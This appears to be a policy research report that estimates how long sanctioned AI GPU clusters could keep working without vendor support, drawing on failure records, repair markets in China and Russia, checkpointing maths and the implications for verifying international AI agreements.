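Some much older chips still work. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro, which says that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilization. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server, and the oldest A100s date from 2020. We can't tell from either statement how many chips failed, since Amazon could have replaced every GPU in a server without retiring it. But both are hard to reconcile with a maximum lifespan of three years.

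### Worn out, written off or outclassed

The strongest argument that GPUs have short useful lives is economic. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. The physical part of the argument relies on the same unnamed architect, but the economic part does not. Nvidia's GB200 answers users' requests four to five times faster than the H100, so a company with three-year-old chips may be unable to compete even if they all still work.

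Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life in a company's accounts. If Microsoft spends $40 billion on computing hardware and writes it off over three years, the cost is about $13 billion a year. Over six years, the annual cost is about half that, and the company reports a larger profit. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. This dispute is about prices and profits, and either side could be right without knowing how often GPUs fail.

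Nvidia replies that owners move older chips from training to inference (running finished models) or to general scientific computing, and that other buyers want them too. Alpine Macro adds that better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch.

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar argues that Nvidia sells far more chips than the second-hand market could absorb at good prices. By December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar thinks those prices barely cover running costs. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity also has reason to scrap a working GPU, because a newer one would do more with the same power. The gain depends on the comparison, and *AI Chip Lifespans* cites an index that rates Blackwell chips about 25 times as efficient as older ones. Goedecke's figures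 imply that the B100 is two and a half times as efficient as the A100.

The falling rental prices are good evidence that old chips lose value quickly. They are also evidence that the chips survive, because an A100 can only be rented out if it still works. The argument for scrapping working GPUs assumes that the owner can buy better ones. An owner under a ban can't, so it would keep its old GPUs running even as they fell further behind the newer chips its rivals were buying.

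### A treaty that assumes short lives

The difference between wearing out and losing value matters for at least one proposed agreement. The website If Anyone Builds It publishes a draft treaty on superintelligence that would let member countries trade AI chips under monitoring. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. One reason given in the notes to the draft is that "the lifecycle of AI chips is typically only a few years". A country could otherwise join, build up its supplies and then withdraw.

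This is a reasonable description of how often rich companies replace their chips, but the evidence doesn't support it as a claim about how long the chips work. Even Titan, with its defective cards, would still have had about 80 percent of its GPUs after four years if none had been replaced. A country that withdrew with a large stock of chips without such defects could probably use most of them for longer than that, and with no newer ones available, it would have less reason to scrap them while they still worked.

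The drafters are still right to worry more about chipmaking equipment, since a factory can keep making more chips for years. But the notes understate the risk from chip sales. The drafters can't rely on a departing member's chips wearing out within a few years to limit what that member can do.

### What an older, cooler machine can tell us

Titan's K20X GPUs ran under easier conditions than today's GPUs in at least one respect, because they gave off less heat. The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer* reports that the machine drew five to six megawatts on a normal day. That is about 300 watts for each node, including its ordinary processor, while a single modern GPU can give off more than twice as much. The K20X also had six gigabytes of conventional memory, whereas today's AI GPUs use stacked memory, so Titan's record provides no evidence of how stacked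 memory ages.

The 43 percent in the table therefore can't be used as a forecast for an AI cluster. It would have been much higher without the bad resistors, but might have been lower with today's heat and more complicated packaging. Liquid cooling, as used at Delta, further complicates the comparison because a liquid-cooled chip can use more power without running hotter.

The effect of temperature is more likely to apply to other GPUs. On Titan, GPUs that ran about 6°C cooler lasted roughly twice as long. Part of that difference may be specific to the faulty resistors, so the same doubling can't be assumed elsewhere. But heat speeds up many kinds of wear in electronics, and an owner who can't replace GPUs can run them slower to keep them cooler.

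Better evidence on modern chips may come soon, because the first A100s are now six years old. If Amazon or another large operator published how many it had replaced, those figures would be a much better guide to today's GPUs than the data from Titan.

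## AI hardware already cut off from its makers

Owners in China and Russia already run Nvidia GPUs that the company won't service. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and the United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China that September. But smugglers supply both countries, and Nvidia resumed small, tightly controlled shipments to China in September 2026 (Fadilpasic, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, 2026). The evidence is thin because no owner in either country has published a failure record like Meta's or Delta's. Most of it comes from interviews with repairers, the trade press and supercomputer rankings.

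### The repair trade in Shenzhen

The fullest account is a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that their own work was mainly on H100s. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a 256-server test room that simulated its customers' data centres. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs in 2025 and could repair up to 200 a month.

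Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It can't legally replace restricted chips in China. The first Shenzhen firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the second charges about a tenth of the GPU's original price. At those prices, a repair would be worth trying even if only one in five worked, so strong demand is weak evidence of how often repairs succeed. Neither firm gave a success rate or said where its parts came from.

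Nvidia's spokesperson called using restricted products without official support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But customers send in hundreds of chips a month for repair, which suggests they find it worthwhile. Nvidia has an interest in discouraging these customers, though, and the repairers have an interest in making their business sound large.

People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. They mostly see broken chips, so their range, which looks much worse than Delta's record, probably describes the ages of chips that broke. It gives little indication of how many didn't break. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so in July 2025 no repairer could have seen one that had lasted more than about five years. The same people said that failures were increasing among GPUs that had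 run around the clock for years, which may be an early sign of wear-out.

Later reports give no new repair counts, but higher prices have made repairs more valuable. After a crackdown on smuggling, five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026). In November 2026 traders in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with newer B300 GPUs, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). If such a server holds the usual eight GPUs, that is about $425,000 per GPU, so an owner would pay for a very difficult repair before buying another GPU.

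### What a skilled workshop can mend

An H100 for a large server is a circuit board with power components, connectors and one large package that holds the processor and its stacked memory. Repairing the board is fairly ordinary electronics work, but a fault inside the package usually means finding a replacement package.

The Shenzhen firms offer software tests, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of circuit boards and memory, and replacement of broken parts. Ekoi's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an advertisement from a workshop in Japan, gives a more detailed list for the H100 and its successor, the H200. The table combines these offers with what is known about how the hardware is built.

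| Fault | Repair | New processor or package needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed server fan | Repair or swap it | No |
| Blown power component on the GPU's board | Solder on a new one | No |
| Cracked solder under the package | Lift the package, renew the solder balls and refit it | No |
| Broken connector or circuit trace | Repair under a microscope | No |
| Failed memory chip on a gaming card | Solder on a new chip | No |
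| Failed memory stack on an H100 | Ekoi says it can replace the stack | Usually |
| Dead processor or cracked package base | Fit a package from another GPU | Yes |

Ekoi's claim about memory stacks is surprising, because thousands of microscopic joints connect each stack to the silicon beneath it, and replacing a stack without ruining the processor is close to the work of a chip-packaging factory. The company gives no success rate, so it is safer to keep assuming that when one stack fails, the whole package is lost.

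Workshops can also move whole packages between boards. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and sometimes build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own. One man its reporters met thought removing a GPU and renewing its solder balls was no big deal. In October 2026 a leaked video appeared to show workshops moving processors and memory from RTX 5090 gaming cards onto server boards. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) repeats an estimate, based only on that footage, that thousands of cards are converted each day. Gaming cards are easier to work on because their memory chips sit outside the package, but the video suggests that many Chinese technicians can handle large packages.

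A workshop without new parts can still recover some dead GPUs by moving a good package onto a good board. Suppose half of all dead GPUs have only a bad board and the other half only a bad package. Even if the workshop could repair neither, it could make one working GPU from every two dead ones. If 80 percent had bad packages, it would recover only 20 percent, because only the remaining GPUs would have good packages to transplant.

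### Liquid-cooled servers and racks

Nvidia's engineers tend to replace large units. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a thread on the company's developer forum, an owner asks what to do about one faulty GPU out of eight. According to the reply, when a whole GPU tray fails, Nvidia sends a new tray and a technician, and the customer returns the old one. An owner without support has to repair or replace smaller parts.

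Liquid cooling makes that work more awkward. On one liquid-cooled server with H100s or H200s, it requires two people, a lift that can bear 181 kilograms, and special kits for the thermal material and the water loop, according to Lenovo's service guide. The other tools are screwdrivers and alcohol wipes. A trained local crew could probably do the work, although a badly sealed joint can leak onto working hardware.

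Nvidia's rack-scale systems are likely to be harder to maintain. The GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs in one rack, and each of its boards has two GPUs and a CPU soldered in place. Suppose each GPU has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. If technicians can replace GPUs individually, the fleet shrinks by 2 percent a year. If they can replace only whole boards, and a board with one dead GPU is useless, it shrinks by about 4 percent, plus losses from CPU failures. In practice, the surviving GPU could probably still do smaller jobs. The GPUs in a rack also share cooling and an internal network, so one fault can stop all 72, compared with eight in earlier systems.

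Nobody has published a repair record for such racks outside Nvidia's support. One may eventually come from China, where banned racks with Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200, have turned up in a data centre (Haslam, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*). Ekoi refuses to repair B200s because they are still under Nvidia's warranty, which suggests that independent workshops have had little practice on this generation.

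### Russian servers after the vendors left

Nvidia, Dell, HPE, Cisco and other suppliers withdrew from Russia in 2022. According to Kholodnova's *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia*, Nvidia stopped sales in March and stopped licensing software for cloud gaming in July. In September the United States banned supplies of advanced GPUs to Russia. Warranty returns to the makers largely ended with the withdrawals, and independent Russian companies took over much of the servicing.

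In prog.world's *Stumbling Blocks and Other Stories about the Everyday Life of Service Support*, engineers at one of these companies say they began to stock both versions of a storage controller after a mix-up between the two. They also collected screenshots of the controllers' web pages so that they could tell remotely which version a customer had, which they could have asked the maker if they'd had its support. Tape libraries for backup became hard to buy in 2022, partly because so few companies make the drives.

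Ordinary parts still reach Russia. Russian companies sell imported drives and memory as server spares, according to The Insider, and 35,000 servers reached the country in 2024. Quality is a bigger problem than supply. The Russian IT company K2Tech estimates that 18.2 percent of parts for servers and storage were counterfeit by the end of 2025, and close to 80 percent in some segments, according to www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026). Fakes of Dell EMC parts were the most common. If every fake were useless, an 18 percent share would reduce the supply of working parts that get past the restrictions by 18 percent.

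Much of the equipment predates the withdrawals. The distributor OCS surveyed 173 IT managers between March and May 2025, and 66 percent put the average age of their servers and storage above three years (OCS's *Корпоративные парки серверов и СХД в 2025 году* (2025)). Seventeen percent put it above five years. The average across all companies is probably higher, because OCS surveyed only companies that had bought such equipment in 2024.

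The first sign of widespread breakdown came in the second half of 2025, in data-centre buildings more than in their computers. Accidents rose sharply in data centres built 10 to 15 years earlier and affected a fifth of Russia's commercial sites, according to the news outlet RBC, cited by www1.ru (2026). Experts blamed old power and cooling equipment, missing foreign components, empty spare-parts stocks and years of saving on maintenance. Equipment of that age would have needed replacing anyway. Two of the largest operators, Sber and RTK-TsOD, said they had found substitutes and had no problems, though both have an incentive not to admit any.

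### Russia's largest AI machines

Four of Russia's most powerful computers contain A100s and date from before the withdrawals. Three belong to the internet company Yandex and one to the bank Sber. The table combines rankings from RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021), T-invariant's *Sanity Check* (2024) and the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard calculation. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

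| Machine | Owner | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, mid-2024 | Rank, June 2026 | Petaflops in June 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 19 | 42 | 101 | 21.53 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 36 | 69 | 134 | 16.02 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 40 | 79 | 161 | 12.81 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 43 | 83 | 167 | 11.95 |

The three Yandex machines fell in rank only because faster ones joined the list. Their scores are identical to those in EWDN's *Yandex supercomputers top entries from Russia and Eastern Europe*, which dates from 2021, so the fall isn't evidence of decay. The unchanged scores don't show that all the GPUs still work either, because rankings record a machine as it was when its owner submitted the result, as Kuleshov and Nikitenko explain in *An Approach to Analyzing the Entries of HPC Systems in Supercomputer Ratings* (2026). They also cite an older finding that a machine's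 rank number doubles each year on average. By that rule, Chervonenkis would have been about 450th by June 2026.

Chervonenkis has 199 servers with eight GPUs each, or about 1,600 GPUs. If 1 to 3 percent of them had failed permanently each year since March 2022 and nobody had repaired or replaced any, Yandex would have lost 65 to 190 GPUs, or 4 to 12 percent, by June 2026. The ranking would not show this loss.

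Reports of a Russian AI crisis mostly describe a lack of new hardware. Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), a translation of a Reuters report, says Russian supercomputers run on outdated GPUs and the country cannot get advanced ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Sber relies partly on stockpiled Western GPUs and wants Huawei chips for its AI model. According to TechCentral.ie, companies can hardly get new power connections in the Moscow region, which has three quarters of the country's commercial data-centre capacity.

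Supplies have become tighter too. Antipov's *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (2026) reports that the price of an Nvidia server in Russia has reached a million dollars, and CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites a company's statement that unofficial imports of GPU servers have fallen sharply. Yet Russian companies used about six times as much cloud GPU time in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. That growth would be hard to achieve if the installed base were shrinking quickly.

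### Drivers, licences and firmware

The clearest harm from denied software came in July 2022, when Nvidia stopped renewing Russian licences for Grid, which divides a GPU among several users. A server with two Nvidia cards could then serve only two cloud-gaming customers instead of eight, according to Andreikovets's *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*. The cards still worked. The same report warned of trouble for supercomputers at Sber, Yandex and the phone company MTS, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

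Grid, Nvidia's software for sharing GPUs, was unusually easy to withhold. Nvidia distributes the drivers for its current GPU-sharing software only to registered customers, through a licensing portal. AI training uses the ordinary driver, which needs no such licence, and an owner who has a copy can install it on any number of servers without contacting Nvidia.

Blocks on ordinary drivers have been brief or possible to bypass. On 23 October 2024 Nvidia's website blocked driver downloads in Russia and Belarus, though Volokita's *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (2024) notes that users could still get the files through a VPN, which disguises their location. Access returned the next day, and www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributes the block to a probable technical error. Intel did block Russian downloads, but later restored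 them because of its warranty obligations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

No maker is publicly known to have disabled an installed AI cluster by withholding software, firmware or a licence. The damage so far has been lost features and extra work. Future chips might be more vulnerable. In 2025 American legislators proposed requiring makers to equip chips with a way to verify their location after sale. A chip that also needed regular permission to run could stop on a fixed date if that permission were not renewed.

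### The share of failures that repair recovers

The local repair term ρ in the fleet formula is the share of GPUs that local repair could save among those that would otherwise be lost for good after resets and reboots have failed. Nobody has published a figure for this share, and the six GPUs replaced at Delta show how uncertain it is. The two H100s had memory errors, so they probably needed new packages. The four A100s would not start, and might all have had repairable power faults or all have had dead processors. Local repair could therefore have saved anywhere from none to two thirds of the six. On Titan, where the resistors failed but the chips were sound, a good workshop might have saved nearly all the failed GPUs.

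A reasonable guess is that experienced workshops could recover a third to two thirds of permanently failed A100s and H100s, counting transplants. That would cut a 2 percent annual loss rate to between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. The share recovered would be lower in the first months of a cut-off in a country without such workshops, and probably lower for rack-scale systems. Some repaired GPUs would fail again. Local workshops would also have to take over other server repairs, including those that IBM left to its vendor.

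Workshop capacity probably won't limit repairs. If 2 percent of GPUs failed each year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose about 200 annually, which the larger Shenzhen firm could handle in less than two weeks.

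## How long a sanctioned AI cluster could keep running

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and its suppliers stop sending parts, engineers and software updates. Whether it still runs "at scale" some years later depends on how many GPUs still work and on the largest job they can usefully do together. The size of that job also depends on how often it stops and how long it takes to restart.

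*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI computing as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. A cluster that had lost nine tenths of its 100,000 GPUs would still qualify, with 10,000 left. The estimates below use stricter thresholds of 80 and 50 percent of the original GPUs.

### How many GPUs would still work

If GPUs fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs or replaces them, the exponential formula gives these times.

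| Permanent loss per year | Time to 80% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 years | 69 years |
| 4% | 5.6 years | 17 years |
| 9% | 2.5 years | 7.7 years |

The 1 percent rate is based on Delta's replacements, and the 9 percent rate is the upper limit from Meta's Llama 3 run. The middle rate is higher than the 1 to 3 percent that seems likely for GPUs alone, so it allows for working GPUs that other faults put out of use. The longest times assume that GPUs never wear out, which proved false on Titan within four years, so they are not forecasts.

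The table also assumes that staff can fix everything in a server except its GPUs. At IBM, 2 to 5 percent of servers had a hardware failure each month. If every failed server stayed out of use, the cluster would fall to 80 percent in 11 months at the lower rate and in four and a half months at the higher one. It would fall to half in 35 months at the lower rate and in 14 months at the higher one.

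Local repair therefore decides whether the cluster lasts for months or years. The next table applies IBM's two rates to different levels of skill.

| Share of server failures that staff can fix | Time to 80% at 2% a month | Time to 80% at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 22 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 9 years | 3.7 years |
| 95% | 19 years | 7.4 years |

A share of 90 percent or more looks achievable, because most server faults don't involve a dead GPU. Kokolis and colleagues traced the faults in 40 servers that kept causing failures in Meta's research clusters. GPUs accounted for 28 percent, ordinary memory for 21 percent and PCIe connections for 15 percent. Network cards, power supplies, processors, optics and firmware made up much of the rest. Many companies make these parts. If the same mix applied to IBM's failures, about 0.8 to 2.1 percent of GPUs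 would fail each year. That fits the estimate of 1 to 3 percent, though 40 servers from another company's clusters are modest evidence.

Technicians can also keep most damaged servers in use by replacing their dead GPUs with good ones from other damaged servers. Suppose 4 percent of GPUs die in a year, at random. The chance that all eight in a server survive is 0.96⁸, or 72 percent, so 28 percent of servers contain at least one dead GPU. If a large job can use only complete servers, the owner loses the use of 3,500 of its 12,500 servers. But the 4,000 dead GPUs would fill only 500 servers. By stripping 500 of the damaged servers and moving their good GPUs into the others, technicians can limit the loss to 4 percent of capacity. They would need to make about 3,000 swaps over the year, or eight a day, which is manageable for a site of this size.

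### How often a large job would stop

Even a fault that destroys nothing can stop all 100,000 GPUs when they are working on one job. Meta has trained at about this size, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* gives a mean time to failure of 18 minutes. Other records give similar or longer times when scaled to 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 56.2 hours between failures on Lablup's 504 GPUs, which scales to about 17 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues project 0.23 hours for a job on 131,072 GPUs, which scales to about 18 minutes. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving training progress, converts the Llama 3 record to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per GPU-hour, which scales to one failure every 30 minutes.

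| Record | Mean time to failure on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Lablup's 504 GPUs | 17 minutes |
| Meta's research clusters | 18 minutes |
| Meta's figure for a job of this size | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3 run | 30 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 50 minutes |

A job that stops every 18 minutes can still make progress if it saves its work often enough. Each checkpoint takes time, but a long gap between checkpoints means more work to repeat after a failure. Let C be the time that training pauses for each checkpoint, τ (tau) the interval between checkpoints, and M the mean time to failure. On average a failure comes halfway through an interval, so the share of time lost is about

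C/τ + τ/(2M)

The loss is smallest when τ = √(2CM), and it then equals

√(2C/M)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule, after researchers who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same interval for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model whose developers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. That would be the best interval if, for example, the job failed twice a day and each checkpoint took 1.6 minutes. Lablup's record also roughly fits the theory. During one stage of training, its checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart, and 23 failed runs lost an average of 0.98 hours each.

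The next table shows the loss on 100,000 GPUs. The two shorter pauses come from *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026). Kokolis and colleagues assume a five-minute pause for their research clusters.

| Pause per checkpoint | Failure every 18 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| 45 seconds | 29% | 22% | 17% |
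| 5 minutes | 75% | 58% | 45% |

The formula is inaccurate unless the pause is much shorter than the time between failures, so the last row shows only that five-minute pauses would be unworkable at this size. Systems that copy the model in the background can cut the pause to seconds.

The rule leaves out restart time, which matters more in very large jobs. Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart a job on about 100,000 GPUs. Reopening the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. Losing ten minutes out of every 18 leaves 44 percent of the time for training. Meta then divided the job into 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, so that the others could keep training while one group recovered. This cut the interruption to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

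In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect restarts to be the main problem in still larger jobs. They project a failure every five minutes on 600,000 GPUs, and restarts that could take more than an hour. In their simulations, GPUs hold overlapping shares of the work, so the remaining GPUs can take over from those that fail. The owner of a very large cluster would need a similar method with or without a ban.

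### Would interruptions stop the job before the GPUs ran out?

As a sanctioned cluster shrinks, its largest job will probably fail less often because it runs on fewer GPUs, provided that the remaining GPUs are at least as reliable as before.

A smaller job fails less often, which can offset much of the loss of GPUs if restarts are slow. With a failure every 18 minutes and ten-minute restarts, 100,000 GPUs do as much work as about 44,000 that never stop. A job on 80,000 GPUs would fail every 22.5 minutes and spend 56 percent of its time training, so it would also do the work of about 44,000. On this accounting, losing a fifth of the GPUs would not reduce the work done. Lee and colleagues use a fuller formula that includes checkpoints and assumes no failures during a restart. Under that formula, with 15-second checkpoints, the smaller job would do 13 percent less work than the larger one. With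 Meta's three-minute stalls and the simpler accounting, it would do 17 percent less.

The size of the largest useful job therefore depends more on recovery software than on the number of dead GPUs. If the owner wants the job to be productive at least 80 percent of the time, a ten-minute restart after each failure limits the job to about 36,000 GPUs. Cutting the interruption to a three-minute stall would raise the limit to 120,000, more than the cluster has.

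A ban on parts and servicing could still make interruptions more frequent, because the owner would keep using suspect hardware and go without firmware fixes. If each GPU caused four times as many failures, the 100,000-GPU job would stop every four and a half minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the job would train only about a quarter of the time, by Lee and colleagues' formula. The owner could respond by running smaller jobs or retiring the worst servers. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 faulty servers, which made up less than 2 percent of each research cluster. After their system began detecting such servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14 to 4 percent.

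Better recovery software would also help, and it is hard to keep from a country. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates faults that need a reset, repair or replacement from those where training can resume on the same hardware. The second kind made up 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The Leto system, whose code the researchers plan to publish, keeps the model in memory and a standby program ready to take over. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, more than 95 percent of the time remained productive even with such a fault every ten minutes. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) reports 92 to 93 percent productive time in small-cluster tests with a failure every 18 minutes. Neither result proves that the software would work as well on 100,000 real GPUs.

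### Spare servers and slow repairs

A large job also needs spare servers to stand in for those under repair. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) presents a simulator for estimating how many. The simulated job runs on 4,096 servers (32,768 GPUs if each server has eight). When a server fails, a spare takes its place. The failed server gets an automatic repair, which takes about two hours, or, if that isn't enough, a manual repair, which takes about two days. The job can also borrow from a pool of 200 servers that run other work. If there are no spares left and none to borrow, the job stalls until repaired servers come back.

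Only the job's recovery time and the wait for a borrowed server made much difference to the training time. Pattabiraman and colleagues conclude that 32 extra servers are enough, although the total they recommend, 4,160, implies 64. Their inputs are illustrative, and they did not test average manual repair times longer than three days.

The default values can be used to estimate the effect of slower repairs. They imply about 72 server failures a day, about 14 of which need manual repair. Each manual repair takes two days, so about 29 servers are in manual repair at any time, and another six are in automatic repair. The 64 extra servers are enough to replace them.

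If manual repairs stopped because parts or specialists were missing, the 64 extra servers and the 200 borrowed ones would last about 18 days. Even if repairs continued, the spares would eventually run out if each repair took more than about 18 days on average. That is within the range Kulkarni and colleagues measured, from 5.5 days for the simplest faults to 36.5 days for the most complicated.

The default failure rate is several times the rate in the Llama 3 run. At the Llama 3 rate, the same spares would last about 12 weeks without manual repair. Even then, the owner could restart the job on fewer servers. But a cluster with plenty of working GPUs could run into trouble within weeks if its technicians had depended on outside help for a fifth of all failures.

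### Scenarios for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

The following scenarios are this report's own calculations, which combine the failure rates above with assumptions about repair and supply. Results longer than 10 years are given as "over 10 years" because no failure record supports a precise figure that far ahead.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Time to 80% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled repair | 2% of GPUs fail a year; workshops recover half; staff fix everything else | Over 10 years | Over 10 years |
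| Central case | 4% a year lost from all causes | 5.6 years | Over 10 years |
| Central case with supplies | As above, plus 5,000 spare GPUs and 1,000 smuggled a year | 9.4 years | Over 10 years |
| Harsh conditions | 9% a year lost | 2.5 years | 7.7 years |
| Common fault | 4% a year for two years, then 23% | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| No server repair | 2–5% of servers lost a month | 11 to 4.5 months | 35 to 14 months |

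The time to 80 percent depends most on the ability to repair ordinary server faults. Cutting the GPU failure rate from 9 to 1 percent multiplies that time by nine. Moving from no server repair to the central case multiplies it by six to 15, and moving to skilled repair increases it further. An owner that already runs 100,000 GPUs would probably have technicians who can replace memory, cables and power supplies, so the last row is unlikely to describe a real cluster for long. For such an owner, three to eight years is a reasonable guess for the time to 80 percent.

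The common-fault scenario uses the 23 percent failure rate from Titan's worst period. It is harsher than Titan's record because it assumes that failures never slow down. At that rate, a stock of 5,000 GPUs would run out in less than three months, compared with 15 months in the central case.

Optical links look less dangerous. Switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 560 such interruptions a year. If every one meant a dead link, and each GPU had its own link, the cluster would lose about 0.6 percent of its links a year. Slow links can do more harm. Kokolis and colleagues report that link faults cut the network bandwidth of one of Meta's research clusters by 50 to 75 percent while Meta was setting it up. Rerouting traffic limits such losses, and an owner that had set up rerouting before a ban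 would still have it afterward.

Cooling caused only two of the interruptions in Meta's job, or 0.3 percent. The danger is a rare fault that affects many servers at once. If a failed pump shut down a tenth of the cluster for six months, the owner would lose 5 percent of that year's computing. But many companies outside the AI industry make pumps and chillers, so replacements would be hard to block.

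Smuggling could keep the cluster at a useful size. By the leakage formula, holding it at 80,000 GPUs would take 3,200 new ones a year at a 4 percent loss rate, or 1,600 at 2 percent. At the Shenzhen asking price for B300 servers, 1,600 GPUs would cost about $680 million a year, though older models would be far cheaper.

China could also use its own chips. *Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and projects that it will grow to 141,000 by early 2028. That increase of 60,000 in little more than a year would be many times the computing power that a 100,000-GPU cluster would lose.

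Huawei's chips would be hard to add to a job built for Nvidia's. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, though it thinks developers could train on them at extra cost. The owner would more likely give other work to the Huawei chips and save its Nvidia GPUs for the largest job. Huawei's output is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable stacked memory as China will make for it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Most other countries could not replace their losses with domestic chips.

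### Falling behind

A cut-off cluster would fall behind its rivals much faster than it wore out. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the largest had the power of 1.5 million by November 2026. A cluster that led the world in September 2024 and was then cut off would have had about a fifteenth of the leader's computing power by the end of that period. Only about 8 percent of its GPUs would have failed, assuming a 4 percent annual loss.

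The record size for an AI cluster has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. The next table shows a cluster that matches the record on the day of the ban and then loses 4 percent of its GPUs a year.

| Years after the ban | GPUs still working | Size relative to the record, if it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 11 months |
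|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 29% | 45% |
| 2 | 92% | 9% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 3% | 9% |

The chips also become outdated. Epoch AI measured how long each design stayed in use for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from a chip's release to its last frontier model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. If GPUs failed at 4 percent a year, about 14 percent of a cluster's GPUs would fail in 3.9 years, so most would still work when leading developers stopped using them for frontier models.

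This sets back a country that wants to lead in AI, but it doesn't make its old cluster harmless. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods multiply what the same hardware can do by about three each year, with a range of two to six. If the owner could use those methods, a cluster that lost 4 percent of its GPUs in a year could still do the equivalent of nearly three times as much training as before.

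*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether states could verify AI agreements. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that progress will be this rapid and that developers will be able to train large models across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If both hold, the owner of a shrinking cluster could combine it with others, and a fixed limit on the number of chips would offer less protection every year.

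### Training runs and violations of an agreement

Large training runs take weeks or months. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice because a developer could get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods. A cut-off owner can't wait for better chips, so it would have more reason to accept a longer run. The next table compares 54 days, the period covered by Meta's Llama 3 record, with nine months, assuming that training speed is proportional to the number of working GPUs.

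| Loss rate | Still working after 54 days | After nine months | Time to finish a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GPUs a year | 99.9% | 99% | 9.0 months |
| 4% of GPUs a year | 99% | 97% | 9.1 months |
| 9% of GPUs a year | 99% | 93% | 9.3 months |
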